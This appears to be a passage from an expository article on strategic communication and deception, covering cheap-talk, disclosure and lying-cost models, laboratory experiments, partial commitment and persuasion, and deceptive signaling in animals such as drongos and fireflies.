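So the judge does better to let a biased expert decide than to ask for advice. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, credits this result to the economist Wouter Dessein, who showed that delegation is better in this setting whenever cheap talk can convey any information.

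The vagueness hurts the witness too. In every equilibrium, the judge's awards equal the true loss on average, so the average award is $40,000 less than the witness wants. His expected squared loss is the judge's plus *b*². In the four-interval equilibrium, the judge's is 0.0132 and the witness's is 0.0148. If he always revealed the exact figure and she believed him, hers would be 0 and his 0.0016. Both would therefore prefer full revelation if they could agree on it before he learned the figure. But once he knows it, he wants to add $40,000, and the judge knows this. If he could commit in advance, he would commit to revealing everything, unlike the prosecutor, who uses commitment to conceal information.

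The game also has equilibria with one, two or three intervals. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the witness learns the loss both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the judge does better in it as the bias shrinks. The last interval may add very little. With a bias of 0.04, moving from three intervals to four lowers the judge's average squared error only from 0.0135 to 0.0132, because the fourth interval covers only losses below $10,000.

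The conflict of interest makes the witness vague, but it doesn't mislead the judge on average. The wording matters little, because a judge who understood the practice would award $345,000 whether the witness said "between $180,000 and $510,000" or named a random figure in that range. Whether the random figure is a lie depends on how one defines lying.

### Evidence that cannot be faked

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, studied a sender who can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the prosecutor can always prove a guilty defendant's guilt but can never fake the proof. He will produce it against all 30 guilty defendants in 100, so when he produces nothing, the judge concludes that the defendant is innocent. The prosecutor gets 30 convictions, half as many as under commitment, and every verdict is correct.

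With many possible states, unraveling gives the same result, because the silent sender with the best news always gains by speaking up. A sender might instead try a statement that is true but incomplete. For example, a plaintiff who wants as much money as possible could prove only that he lost "at least $200,000". The judge can guard against this by assuming the smallest loss the statement allows and awarding $200,000. A plaintiff who lost $500,000 will then prove the full amount. So will every other plaintiff, except that one who lost nothing has no reason to prefer either course, since he receives nothing either way.

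Unraveling stops early if proof is expensive. Suppose an audit of the plaintiff's losses costs him $50,000. Plaintiffs who lost less than $100,000 will not pay for one, and the judge awards every silent plaintiff $50,000, the average of their losses. A plaintiff who lost exactly $100,000 ends up with $50,000 either way, because with an audit he would be awarded $100,000 but pay $50,000 for the proof.

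Unraveling also stops early if the judge can't tell whether the plaintiff has any evidence to withhold. Suppose half of all plaintiffs have no records, regardless of how much they lost. Silence is then weaker evidence of a small loss, because the judge can't distinguish a plaintiff who is withholding records from one who has none. In equilibrium, plaintiffs with records reveal them only if they lost more than about $414,000, and the judge awards that amount to everyone who stays silent. Kartik also notes that the argument requires some assumptions about preferences. A judge who doesn't know whether a witness wants a high or a low award can't tell which interpretation of his silence is the skeptical one.

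### When lying has a price

Kartik studies the cases between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, where the sender can lie but doing so has a downside for him. A liar may risk a penalty if audited, have to work to falsify the books, or dislike lying.

The prosecutor example shows the effect of a moderate penalty for lying when there are only two states. Suppose the penalty for a false accusation is half as large as the prosecutor's gain from a conviction. If the judge convicted everyone he accused, he would accuse every innocent defendant. If she acquitted them all, he would have no reason to lie, and she should then believe him. In equilibrium, he accuses all the guilty defendants and three in seven innocent ones, and she convicts half of those he accuses, which makes his expected gain from a false accusation equal to the penalty.

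| Prosecutor's position | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to an investigation | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Can say anything for free | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Pays half a conviction's worth per lie | 30 | 15 | 70 |
| Can prove guilt but cannot fake it | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The judge gains nothing from this penalty for lying, because everyone the prosecutor accuses is again equally likely to be guilty or innocent. She benefits only if the penalty is at least as large as the value of a conviction to him.

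Lying costs help the judge much more in the damages case. Kartik's example has the same bias *b* and quadratic payoffs, but the witness's payoff also falls by *k* × (claim − true loss)². If *k* is 1, a $40,000 lie hurts him as much as an award $40,000 away from his ideal. For most losses, he then claims about $40,000 more than the truth. The judge knows this and subtracts $40,000 to get the true loss. Each extra dollar the witness claims raises the award by a dollar but also increases the penalty for lying, and these effects balance when he inflates by *b*/*k*. If *k* were 1/2, he would add $80,000.

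The witness suffers for his lies even though they fool nobody. If he gave an honest figure, the judge would still subtract $40,000 and award less than the true loss.

This works only as long as the witness has room to exaggerate. If no claim can exceed $1 million, a witness whose client lost $990,000 can't add $40,000. Kartik's equations imply that every witness whose client lost more than about $945,000 claims the full million, and the judge awards them all about $972,000. Exaggeration starts at zero for a loss of zero and reaches nearly $40,000 by the time the loss is $150,000. Kartik proves that some witnesses with the largest losses all make the maximum claim however high the cost of lying is, although this group shrinks as the cost rises. The judge's typical error here is still under $4,000, compared with $115,000 when lying has no cost.

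Kartik shows that lying costs also reverse Dessein's advice if *k* is at least 1/4 and the bias is below 3/16, so that the judge does better to listen to the witness than to let him decide. Some information gets through even when the bias is 1/4 or more, which is too large for cheap talk, as long as the bias is below *k* + 1/4. As *k* approaches zero, almost all witnesses make the highest claims, and the judge learns only what she could have learned from cheap talk.

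A credulous judge can have a similar effect. If the witness thinks she may take his figure literally, he has to worry that a wildly inflated claim will bring a larger award than even he wants.

### What people do in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer drew one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who sent a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. She earned the most if her action matched the number, and the sender earned the most if her action exceeded the number by a bias *d*. No two people played each other more than once, so no one could benefit from a reputation for honesty.

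Cai and Wang measured communication by correlations, which are 1 when two numbers move together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. They compared these correlations with those in the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias *d* | State and message: predicted / actual | State and action: predicted / actual | Receiver's points: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 110.0 / 101.8 |
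| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 87.4 / 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.21 | 71.6 / 65.8 |

As the theory predicts, less information reached the receiver as the players' interests diverged. But except at the smallest bias, senders revealed more than any equilibrium allows. At a bias of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information and the receiver should expect an average state of 5 whatever the message. Yet when senders sent "5", the state averaged 3.25.

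Receivers didn't benefit from this extra honesty. At a bias of 4, they followed the messages too closely and averaged 65.8 points, when they would have averaged 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9 instead of the predicted 29.5. At biases of 1.2 and 2, the messages carried more information than predicted, but the receivers' actions tracked the state less well than in equilibrium. The results changed little when senders had only noisy information. In a session of 31 rounds, Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning.

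Later experiments also found that senders reveal more than the equilibrium predicts. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found this in Taiwan with a five-state game and a simpler three-state version. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders competed for one receiver's attention, with many possible states and each sender's bias kept private. These senders also revealed too much, by exaggerating, and they exaggerated more as the game went on. Their messages resemble the inflated claims in Kartik's model more than the vague ones in Crawford and Sobel's, and clear intervals rarely appear in experiments of this kind.

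One explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. Some of Cai and Wang's senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard. A slightly more sophisticated sender, who expects to be believed, names the action he wants. A slightly more sophisticated receiver, who expects that lie, subtracts the bias. Cai and Wang could assign about 75 percent of their subjects to some level of reasoning, and the resulting mixture, with some random error, reproduced both the correlations and the average payoffs. Lafky, Lai and Lim explain that messages from this mixture stay informative because a few steps of reasoning remove only part of the honest starting point, while unlimited reasoning would remove all of it.

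Another explanation is that people dislike lying. Uri Gneezy introduced the standard test in 2005. In his game, a sender tells a receiver which of two options pays her more, but he earns more if she chooses the option that pays her less. Later studies found that people lie more often when they gain more from it and when the lie does less harm. However, a truthful message in this game can also be meant to deceive. When Matthias Sutter repeated the game in 2009 and asked senders what they expected, a significant fraction had told the truth expecting the receiver to choose the other option.

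Vanberg, in *Who never tells a lie?*, found the same problem in a later study by Sanjiv Erat and Gneezy. The sender knew the result of a die roll, and both players earned $30 if the receiver guessed it wrong but only $20 if she guessed right. The receiver didn't know the payoffs. Although a successful lie would have helped both players, 35 percent of senders told the truth, which many economists took as evidence that people consider lying wrong in itself. When Vanberg repeated the game, 32 of the 106 senders (30 percent) told the truth. But 24 of those 32 expected the receiver to pick a different number from the one they sent, so most of them thought the truth would bring the higher payoff. By Vanberg's estimates, between 6 and 16 percent of senders behaved as if they objected to lying as such. Senders had reported their expectations in an unpaid questionnaire, so Vanberg ran two further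 experiments in which they could be confident that the receiver would follow their message, and found no evidence of a pure aversion to lying.

That result concerns lies that help everyone. Kartik's model requires only a cost to lying in the case at hand, and people may well object to lies that hurt the listener, like those in Cai and Wang's game. Motives also matter in Babin and Chauhan's *Replication* (2024), where misreporting in a setting modeled on remote work was highest when it benefited a prominent charity.

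These effects may be smaller than published studies suggest. In *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research*, Bartoš examined 286 statistical tests from 99 articles and estimated that few of the findings would replicate and that many studies with weaker results were missing from the literature. In 11 of the 61 articles that reported several tests, the results looked too good to be true. The evidence that people reveal more than cheap-talk theory predicts is stronger, because several groups have found it in different versions of the game.

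Fréchette (2017) reports an experiment that varied whether messages were verifiable and how much power the sender had to commit. Senders learned to exploit commitment, and receivers learned how to respond to it. For both kinds of message, commitment changed the amount of information conveyed in the direction theory predicts. However, senders conveyed more information than theory predicts when they couldn't lie and less when they could.

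## What happens when commitment is weak or the receiver misreads the evidence?

The prosecutor gets his 60 percent conviction rate only if he carries out the investigation exactly as announced and the judge draws the right conclusion from the report. The possibility that he might tamper with the report usually hurts him rather than the judge, but if she misreads it, she can end up worse off than if she had never seen it.

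### A report the prosecutor might rewrite

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who can commit only some of the time. He announces a disclosure rule, but the rule produces the message only with some probability, called credibility. Otherwise the sender learns the state and chooses the message himself. The receiver knows the probability but can't tell whether a particular message came from the rule or was chosen by the sender.

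Suppose that the prosecutor's laboratory follows the announced procedure with probability *c* and otherwise lets him write the report. He always writes "guilty". If the official procedure wrongly reports a share *e* of innocent defendants as guilty, the overall share of innocent defendants who get a "guilty" report is

*ce* + (1 − *c*)

Guilty defendants always get a guilty report, so the judge convicts as long as at most 3/7 of innocent defendants get one too. The prosecutor can stay within that limit by making the official procedure more accurate to offset his own false reports. If *c*, the probability that the official procedure produces the report, is 0.8, he falsely accuses 20 percent of innocent defendants himself, and the official procedure can accuse at most 2/7 of the innocent defendants it handles.

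| Chance that the report is official | Official error rate he chooses | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/7 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 2/7 | 60 | 70 |
| 2/3 | 1/7 | 60 | 70 |
| 4/7 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| Below 4/7 | (none works) | 0 | 70 |

When *c* is 4/7, the official procedure is perfectly accurate, and all 30 false accusations come from the prosecutor. Below 4/7, even a perfectly accurate procedure can't get him any convictions. If *c* is 1/2, for example, 35 innocent defendants and 30 guilty ones get a "guilty" report, so the judge acquits them all.

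The general method in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the same threshold. A sender who writes his own message always picks one that gets him his best outcome, so the prosecutor gets a conviction whenever he writes the report. Of every 100 defendants, 70 are innocent, and the judge will convict at most 30 of those 70. The prosecutor writes the report for 70 × (1 − *c*) of the innocent defendants, so *c* must be at least 4/7. A formula that Fréchette and colleagues derive for senders of this kind also gives 4/7.

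Lipnowski and colleagues call such a sudden drop a collapse of trust. They prove that whenever the sender benefits from commitment, a collapse occurs for some prior and some level of credibility. But it almost never occurs at full credibility, so a slight doubt about an institution rarely hurts the sender much. The prosecutor, for example, loses nothing until he writes more than three in seven reports himself.

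### Doubts that help the receiver

The judge gets 70 correct verdicts in 100 however credible the laboratory is. In other cases the receiver does better with a less credible sender. Lipnowski and colleagues give the example of a head of state who wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment (2 units) earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while a small investment (1 unit) earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. The firm makes the large investment if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 3/4, the small one if the chance is between 1/4 and 3/4, and none if the chance is below 1/4.

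With full credibility, the leader's best report leaves the firm's probability of a good economy at either 3/4 or 1/4. The firm invests 2 after the favorable report and 1 after the unfavorable one, for an average of 1.5. Its expected profit is 1/4, which it would also earn with no report.

Now suppose the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time. The leader will issue the favorable report whenever he can interfere, so a favorable report is weaker evidence. To keep it convincing, he has to commission a fully accurate official report. The firm then invests 2 after a favorable report and nothing after an unfavorable one. Average investment falls to 4/3, but the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If credibility falls any further, the leader can't get a large investment, and the firm invests 1 regardless of the report.

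The firm gains because the leader's original bad news was vague, and he has to make it more precise to keep his good news credible. The prosecutor's report of "innocent" is already conclusive, so the judge's doubts can't make it more informative.

A sender might also carry out the investigation as announced, then secretly run more tests and disclose only the results he likes. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) find that the sender can't get his full commitment payoff if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender can run and if selective disclosure could help him after his best announced test. This doesn't affect the prosecutor, because his best rule leaves him nothing to gain from further tests. It can affect the head of state, whose unfavorable report leaves a one-in-four chance that the economy is good, so another test might produce a better result to disclose.

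### Counting the reports

A receiver often can't see how a sender chooses his messages, but she can count how many times he sends each one. Many universities, for example, publish the distribution of their grades, although outsiders don't see the grading. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a disclosure rule credible if the sender can't gain by secretly switching to another rule that sends each message as often as the original did.

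The prosecutor's rule meets this standard. He has to report "guilty" for 60 of every 100 defendants, and secretly accusing an innocent person in place of a guilty one would still get him 60 convictions. Lin and Liu show that every disclosure rule is credible when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, so such a prosecutor could replace a binding procedure with published statistics.

A used-car dealer can still cheat when buyers see only how many cars he certifies. In Lin and Liu's example, 30 of 100 cars are good and the price is fixed. The dealer gets 2 for each car he sells, 1 for each good car he keeps and 0 for each bad car he keeps. If he could commit, he would certify the 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones, for a payoff of 120. But he can secretly certify 60 bad cars instead and keep all the good ones, which gives him 150. Buyers see 60 certificates either way, so they anticipate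 the switch and buy nothing. Lin and Liu prove that no informative certification rule is credible in this case.

The dealer would rather sell the bad cars, while the buyer wants the good ones. A school and an employer, however, both gain more when an able student is hired than when a weak one is. The school gets 2 for placing an able student and 1 for placing a weak one. It would lose by swapping them, so the count keeps it honest.

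The prosecutor is a fragile case because he doesn't care which defendants he convicts. If he slightly preferred convicting an innocent rival to convicting a guilty stranger, checking the count wouldn't stop him. A small cost of lying would give him a reason not to swap them, since each swap adds two false reports. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) studies a long-lived sender whose audience sees what he did in the past but not what he knew. It finds that if lying has a small cost for him, reputation can support some of the rules a committed sender would choose.

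Published counts seem to have some effect in practice. In 2002 the self-regulatory body for American securities dealers began requiring brokerages to disclose the distribution of their recommendations. In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) cite research showing that "buy" recommendations then fell from 60 to 42 percent of the total, and that prices responded more strongly to those that remained.

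### Can reputation replace commitment?

Suppose the truth about each defendant comes out after the trial, and every new judge can look up the prosecutor's record. Best and Quigley show that the prosecutor still can't recover his commitment payoff, even if he cares about future cases and so has a reason to stick to his rule.

His rule has him accuse some innocent defendants and clear others, and he will follow it only if he is indifferent between the two. An accusation gets him a conviction, so a false one must lose him just as much later, when judges punish him by ignoring his reports for a while. His false accusations therefore gain him nothing overall. By Best and Quigley's formula, his long-run average is at most the equivalent of 30 convictions per 100 defendants, which he could also get by being honest. Honesty would be much better for the judges, who would reach the correct verdict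 every time.

The prosecutor does worse if the record is unreliable. If it is wrong about one defendant in ten, judges will sometimes punish him for a correct accusation, and even an honest prosecutor will average only about 27. In general, Best and Quigley find that reputation can fully replace commitment only if the record is perfect and the sender's best rule involves no randomization.

One of two proposed ways around this uses a weighted coin that lands heads three times in seven. Before each case, the prosecutor shakes the coin under a cup and looks at it, but the judge doesn't see it until after her verdict. He accuses an innocent defendant only if the coin came up heads. Anyone can check afterwards whether he followed this rule, so the false accusations it allows don't count against him. If he has always followed it, he still gets convictions in the full 60 percent of cases.

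The other is a rating agency that tells the public only whether the sender's current rating is good or bad. The agency tests his record after a long run of cases and suspends his good rating for a time if he fails. It doesn't tell receivers when the next test is due. At some moments the sender has done well enough to lie freely, but receivers can't identify those moments, so they respond to his average honesty. This gets him arbitrarily close to his commitment payoff, even if individual reviews are unreliable. The later journal version, *Persuasion for the long run*, reports that coarse summary statistics can support Bayesian persuasion without lowering the sender's payoff, whereas a complete public record often can't. Receivers may not benefit, since the judge is right only 70 times in 100 under the rule the prosecutor would choose.

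These results assume that everyone knows the sender will lie whenever lying benefits him. But receivers might think he could be following some fixed rule on principle. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) explain in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* that if receivers consider a rich enough set of such rules possible, an extremely patient sender can do about as well as one with legal commitment. So whether reputation can replace commitment depends partly on what receivers are willing to believe about the sender's character.

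### Commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues tested partial commitment with 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 if she guessed the color correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever she guessed red. The sender first used sliders to set a public rule, which gave the probability of each message for each color. He then saw the ball and could secretly revise the rule for that color. The receiver's message came from the public rule with 20, 80 or 100 percent probability, and otherwise from the revised one. In half of the treatments, senders could send any message. In the others, they could only name the true color or send an empty message. Each student kept the same role for 25 rounds and changed partners between rounds.

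When lying is allowed in this game, persuasion fails if the level of commitment is below 50 percent. The theory therefore predicts that the sender conveys no information at 20 percent commitment, and the same amount at 80 and 100 percent. The table shows the correlation, over the last ten rounds, between the color of the ball and the guess a rational receiver would have made.

| Chance that the public rule applies | Lying allowed: predicted / actual | Lying impossible: predicted / actual |
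|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 / 0.00 | 1 / 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 / 0.32 | 0.57 / 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 / 0.34 | 0.50 / 0.77 |

When the public rule always applied, receivers guessed red 40 percentage points more often if a "red" message made red the more likely color under that rule than if it did not. The difference fell to 6 points when the rule applied only 20 percent of the time. When the rule applied 80 percent of the time and lying was allowed, senders' public rules scored 0.43 and their secret revisions scored 0.02. No treatment that allowed lying was close enough to the threshold to show whether trust collapses there.

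The theory fails in the bottom row. Under full commitment, a ban on lying should make no difference, because the sender can send the empty message whenever he would otherwise have sent a false or ambiguous one. But messages were more than twice as informative when senders couldn't lie. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this to "commitment blindness". In the 80 percent treatments, about three in ten strategies showed no sign that the sender understood commitment, because he chose the same public rule he would have chosen without it. That rule was to always send "red", which conveys nothing, if lying was allowed, and to reveal the color if it wasn't. A ban on lying may therefore help receivers even when senders can commit.

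Most receivers guessed red once the probability of red passed a threshold, which varied from one receiver to another. Because these receivers departed from Bayes' rule and were more likely to guess red when the evidence was stronger, a sender would have done best with a rule more informative than the theory's.

### Counting one test twice

Other mistakes let the sender gain by misleading the receiver. Suppose the prosecutor submits reports from two laboratories. The judge knows each laboratory's error rate but doesn't realize that both are reporting the same test result. She treats two "guilty" reports as independent evidence, although the second adds nothing to the first.

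If each laboratory reports a share *e* of innocent defendants as guilty, the judge thinks an innocent defendant gets two "guilty" reports with probability *e*². She convicts if 0.3 is at least 0.7*e*², so the prosecutor can raise *e* from 3/7 to the square root of 3/7, about 0.65. He then gets 76 convictions in 100 cases. With more copies, he can use a less accurate test.

| Copies of the same report | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 | Judge's average probability of guilt |
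|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 76 | 54 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 83 | 47 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 94 | 36 | 0.47 |

Three of the guarantees that protected a rational judge fail here. This judge's average posterior no longer equals her prior. The prosecutor obtains more convictions than any form of communication could obtain from a rational judge. The judge would also reach more correct verdicts, 70, if she ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone. With two copies, she believes that half of the people she convicts are guilty, but only 40 percent are.

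The prosecutor has told the judge nothing false and has followed his announced procedure. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) shows that if a receiver treats correlated signals as independent, a sender with an unlimited number of signals can give her any belief he likes in each state.

A judge who kept records could discover the error. She should expect two laboratories to disagree about 32 defendants in 100, but her records would show that they always agree.

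### Explaining the evidence after the fact

Sometimes the facts are already public and the sender only has to interpret them. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study a receiver who accepts a proposed interpretation if it explains the known data better than her own, meaning that it assigns those data a higher probability.

Suppose the defendant left town the day after the crime. The judge thinks half of guilty defendants and half of innocent ones do this, so she learns nothing about his guilt from it. The prosecutor offers another account, in which every guilty person would leave town but only three in seven innocent people would. The probability of the defendant's leaving is 0.5 on the judge's account and 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.6 on the prosecutor's. The prosecutor's account fits better, so the judge adopts it, raises her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5 and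 convicts.

Had the defendant stayed in town, the prosecutor would have said that all guilty people stay to avoid suspicion, while only three in seven innocent people stay. That account also has a fit of 0.6. He therefore gets a conviction in every case, and the judge is right 30 times in 100. Her belief in guilt always ends at 0.5, whether or not the defendant is guilty. A rational judge would ignore the prosecutor's interpretation as cheap talk from someone who always wants a conviction. This judge only compares how well the two accounts fit the fact in front of her, and doesn't consider what he would have said about the opposite fact.

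The need to fit the data does limit the prosecutor. An account that fits at least as well as the judge's own can't raise her probability of guilt above

prior probability of guilt ÷ probability of the data on her own account

which here is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If she had thought that 80 percent of defendants leave town, the limit would be 0.375 and she would acquit one who left. Surprising facts give the prosecutor more room than ordinary ones. So does a long, detailed record, because any particular sequence of events is improbable in advance.

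A defense lawyer could reply that anyone, guilty or innocent, would have left town in those circumstances. This account gives the departure a probability of 1, so no other account can fit it better, and the judge returns to her prior of 0.3. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition between persuaders tends to neutralize the data in this way. This helps the innocent defendant here, but the same reply would also neutralize evidence that did point to guilt.

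### Misjudging the sender

A receiver can also read the evidence correctly and still be wrong about what the sender wants. In *Revealed Persuasion* (Jakobsen 2024), a receiver who overestimates how closely the sender's preferences match her own also overestimates how well she will do, whatever decision she faces. She still can't lose on average by using his evidence, because she sees the disclosure rule before she acts, but she may choose the wrong adviser. A judge who believed that the prosecutor cared only about correct verdicts would expect to be right every time with his evidence. She might then turn down an independent expert who would make her right 90 times in 100, and rely on the prosecutor, with whom she would be right only 70 times.

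Jakobsen also qualifies the idea that more information helps the receiver. Extra evidence would help the judge if the prosecutor's investigation stayed the same, but a prosecutor who expects public information can change what he discloses. Jakobsen proves that extra public information is sure not to harm the receiver in every decision problem only if the two parties' interests coincide or are exactly opposed. In all other cases, it leaves her worse off in some decisions, and in some she would gain by giving up some of her options beforehand.

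## How do deceptive signals evolve and persist?

The prosecutor and the judge both know what "guilty" means, and each can work out what the other stands to gain. Fireflies can't do either, but they still exchange signals, some of which mislead. Evolutionary models replace the players' reasoning with one assumption, that strategies that do better become more common.

### Meaning without a plan

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic signaling game in 1969. In each state, exactly one act is right. Both players get 1 if the receiver performs the right act and 0 otherwise, so neither has a reason to deceive. The signals have no meaning at the start. In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) asks how a population could come to give them one.

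Suppose that hawks and snakes are equally common, and that animals should hide from hawks and climb away from snakes. They can signal with a chirp or a bark. Half of the senders chirp for hawks and bark for snakes, and the other half do the reverse. Among receivers, 60 percent hide at a chirp and climb at a bark, and 40 percent do the reverse. Senders who chirp for hawks therefore get the right response 60 percent of the time, and the others get it 40 percent of the time.

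Skyrms models evolution with the *replicator dynamics*, in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population average and declines if it earns less. With separate generations, the rule is

next share = present share × payoff ÷ average payoff

The share of senders who chirp for hawks rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The receivers' shares stay the same for now because both kinds of receiver did equally well against evenly divided senders. In the next generation, the two majorities reinforce each other, so both grow to 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 0.52 = 0.69. Three generations later, both exceed 99 percent. A chirp now means a hawk rather than a snake only because slightly more receivers happened to hide at a chirp at the start.

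Individuals can also reach a perfect signaling system by learning. Skyrms cites a proof that a sender and a receiver will do so in this simplest game if they become more likely to repeat whatever has worked.

Skyrms once called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty" but withdraws the claim in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*. If nine threats in ten are hawks, and hiding is the right response to a hawk, receivers who always hide are right 90 percent of the time. If half of the senders always chirp and the other half always bark, a few new receivers who respond to the calls will be right only half the time, so they die out. But when mutation is rare and equally frequent in senders and receivers, signaling is sure to evolve as long as the more common state has a probability below about 0.78. High stakes also favor signaling, since ignoring even a rare predator can be fatal.

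With three equally likely states, about 5 percent of simulations without mutation end with one signal being used for two states. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014) report in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that in every such game with more than two states, some starting populations fail to reach perfect signaling.

### Fireflies, butterflies and drongos

Once a signal has a meaning, an animal with different interests can exploit it. Male *Photinus* fireflies flash in search of mates, and the females flash back. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate the reply and eat the males that approach. Some harmless butterflies resemble poisonous ones, so birds leave them alone, which biologists call Batesian mimicry. The red-spotted purple, for example, resembles the poisonous pipevine swallowtail. The viceroy, which resembles the poisonous monarch, is the textbook example but a less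 clear one, because later tests found that birds dislike the taste of viceroys too.

The fork-tailed drongo, a black bird of southern Africa, warns its neighbors of real predators with alarm calls, but it also gives false alarms and takes the food they drop as they flee. The biologist Tom Flower followed 50 ringed drongos in the Kalahari Desert for eleven months. According to National Geographic, food stolen from meerkats and pied babblers (another small bird) made up about a quarter of the drongos' calories, and half of the thefts involved a false alarm.

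In *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014), Flower returned to the question of why victims keep falling for drongos' false alarms. The team observed 64 drongos for about 847 hours and, as IFLScience reports, recorded 688 attempted thefts. Drongos have their own alarm calls but also imitate those of other species. The team counted up to 51 imitated calls, according to *African bird steals food by imitating warning calls* (2014).

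The researchers played recordings to pied babblers that were handling food and timed how long the birds stayed away from it. National Geographic describes three kinds of recording: a drongo's own alarm, a drongo imitating a babbler and a drongo imitating a starling. The babblers stayed away longer after either imitation than after the drongo's own alarm. They ignored a call once they had heard it three times, but fled again if the third alarm imitated a different species.

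The team then followed 42 banded drongos and recorded their calls on 151 occasions when they tried to rob the same target repeatedly. The drongos changed their call on 74 of them. The playbacks are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the order of the calls and could show that variety restores the victims' fear. The field records show that drongos often vary their calls, but they don't show what drongos understand about the effect.

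### How many false alarms will a receiver tolerate?

A babbler that hears an alarm can make two mistakes. If it ignores a true alarm, it risks death, and if it flees from a false one, it loses a meal. Let *q* be the share of alarms that are true, *D* the expected cost of ignoring a true alarm and *F* the cost of fleeing from a false one. Fleeing is the better response as long as

*q* × *D* ≥ (1 − *q*) × *F*, or *q* ≥ *F* ÷ (*F* + *D*)

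If ignoring a true alarm is 20 times as bad as losing a meal, the babbler should flee even when 20 alarms out of 21 are false. The judge follows the same rule but considers her two mistakes equally bad, so she tolerates only one false accusation for each true one. The animal figures in this table are illustrative.

| Receiver | Cost of ignoring a true signal, relative to the cost of believing a false one | Smallest share of true signals that keeps the receiver responding | Most false signals per true one |
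|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Bird that hunts butterflies | 4 | 1/5 | 4 |
| Babbler | 20 | 1/21 | 20 |

If harmless mimics outnumber poisonous butterflies by more than four to one in this example, birds that attack both will eat better than birds that avoid both. The mimics and the poisonous butterflies then both lose their protection. Each additional mimic makes the warning less credible for every butterfly that displays it.

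Victims can do better by distinguishing between alarms. Babblers grow less responsive to a repeated call, so drongos change the call. Siberian jays pay attention to who is calling. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded warnings to breeding jays, which fled sooner and stayed away longer if the caller was a former group member than if it was a neighbor or a stranger. Neighbors sometimes give false warnings to get at the breeders' food. Tufted capuchin monkeys also use false predator alarms when they compete for food, and Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, note that listeners often ignore alarms in that situation.

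If babblers ignored drongos altogether, they would miss warnings of real predators. According to *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, babblers defend themselves better by responding to drongo alarms, but must tolerate the false ones.

### Do honest signals have to be costly?

Many receivers tolerate some lies because the true signals are valuable. Signals may also stay honest because lying would harm the signaler too much. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed this explanation, the *handicap principle*, in 1975. A long tail makes it harder for a peacock to escape predators, and a weak peacock is less likely to survive with one, so peahens can trust a long tail as a sign of strength. Spence had applied similar reasoning to education two years earlier. In 1990 Alan Grafen proved that honest signaling of this kind can be evolutionarily stable.

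John Maynard Smith's *Sir Philip Sidney game* is a simple signaling game named after an Elizabethan poet who, according to legend, gave his water to another wounded soldier. Kane and Zollman study it as a game between a parent and a child. Suppose the child's fitness is 1 if it gets food. Without food, its fitness is 0.1 if it is needy and 0.7 if it is healthy. Giving up the food lowers the parent's fitness by 0.3. Parent and child each count the other's fitness at half its value, because they share half their genes.

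Feeding a needy child is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the parent, which is more than the 0.3 the parent loses by giving up the food. Feeding a healthy child is worth only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the parent would rather keep the food. The healthy child still wants it, because it gains 0.3 and counts its parent's loss as 0.15, for a net gain of 0.15. A needy child's net gain is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. If begging lowers the child's payoff by between 0.15 and 0.75, only needy children will beg, and the parent can trust them.

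One problem with the handicap principle is that researchers have often failed to find the handicaps it requires. Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013) reports experiments indicating that begging is only a small handicap in most bird species, although Kane and Zollman also cite studies that found a large one.

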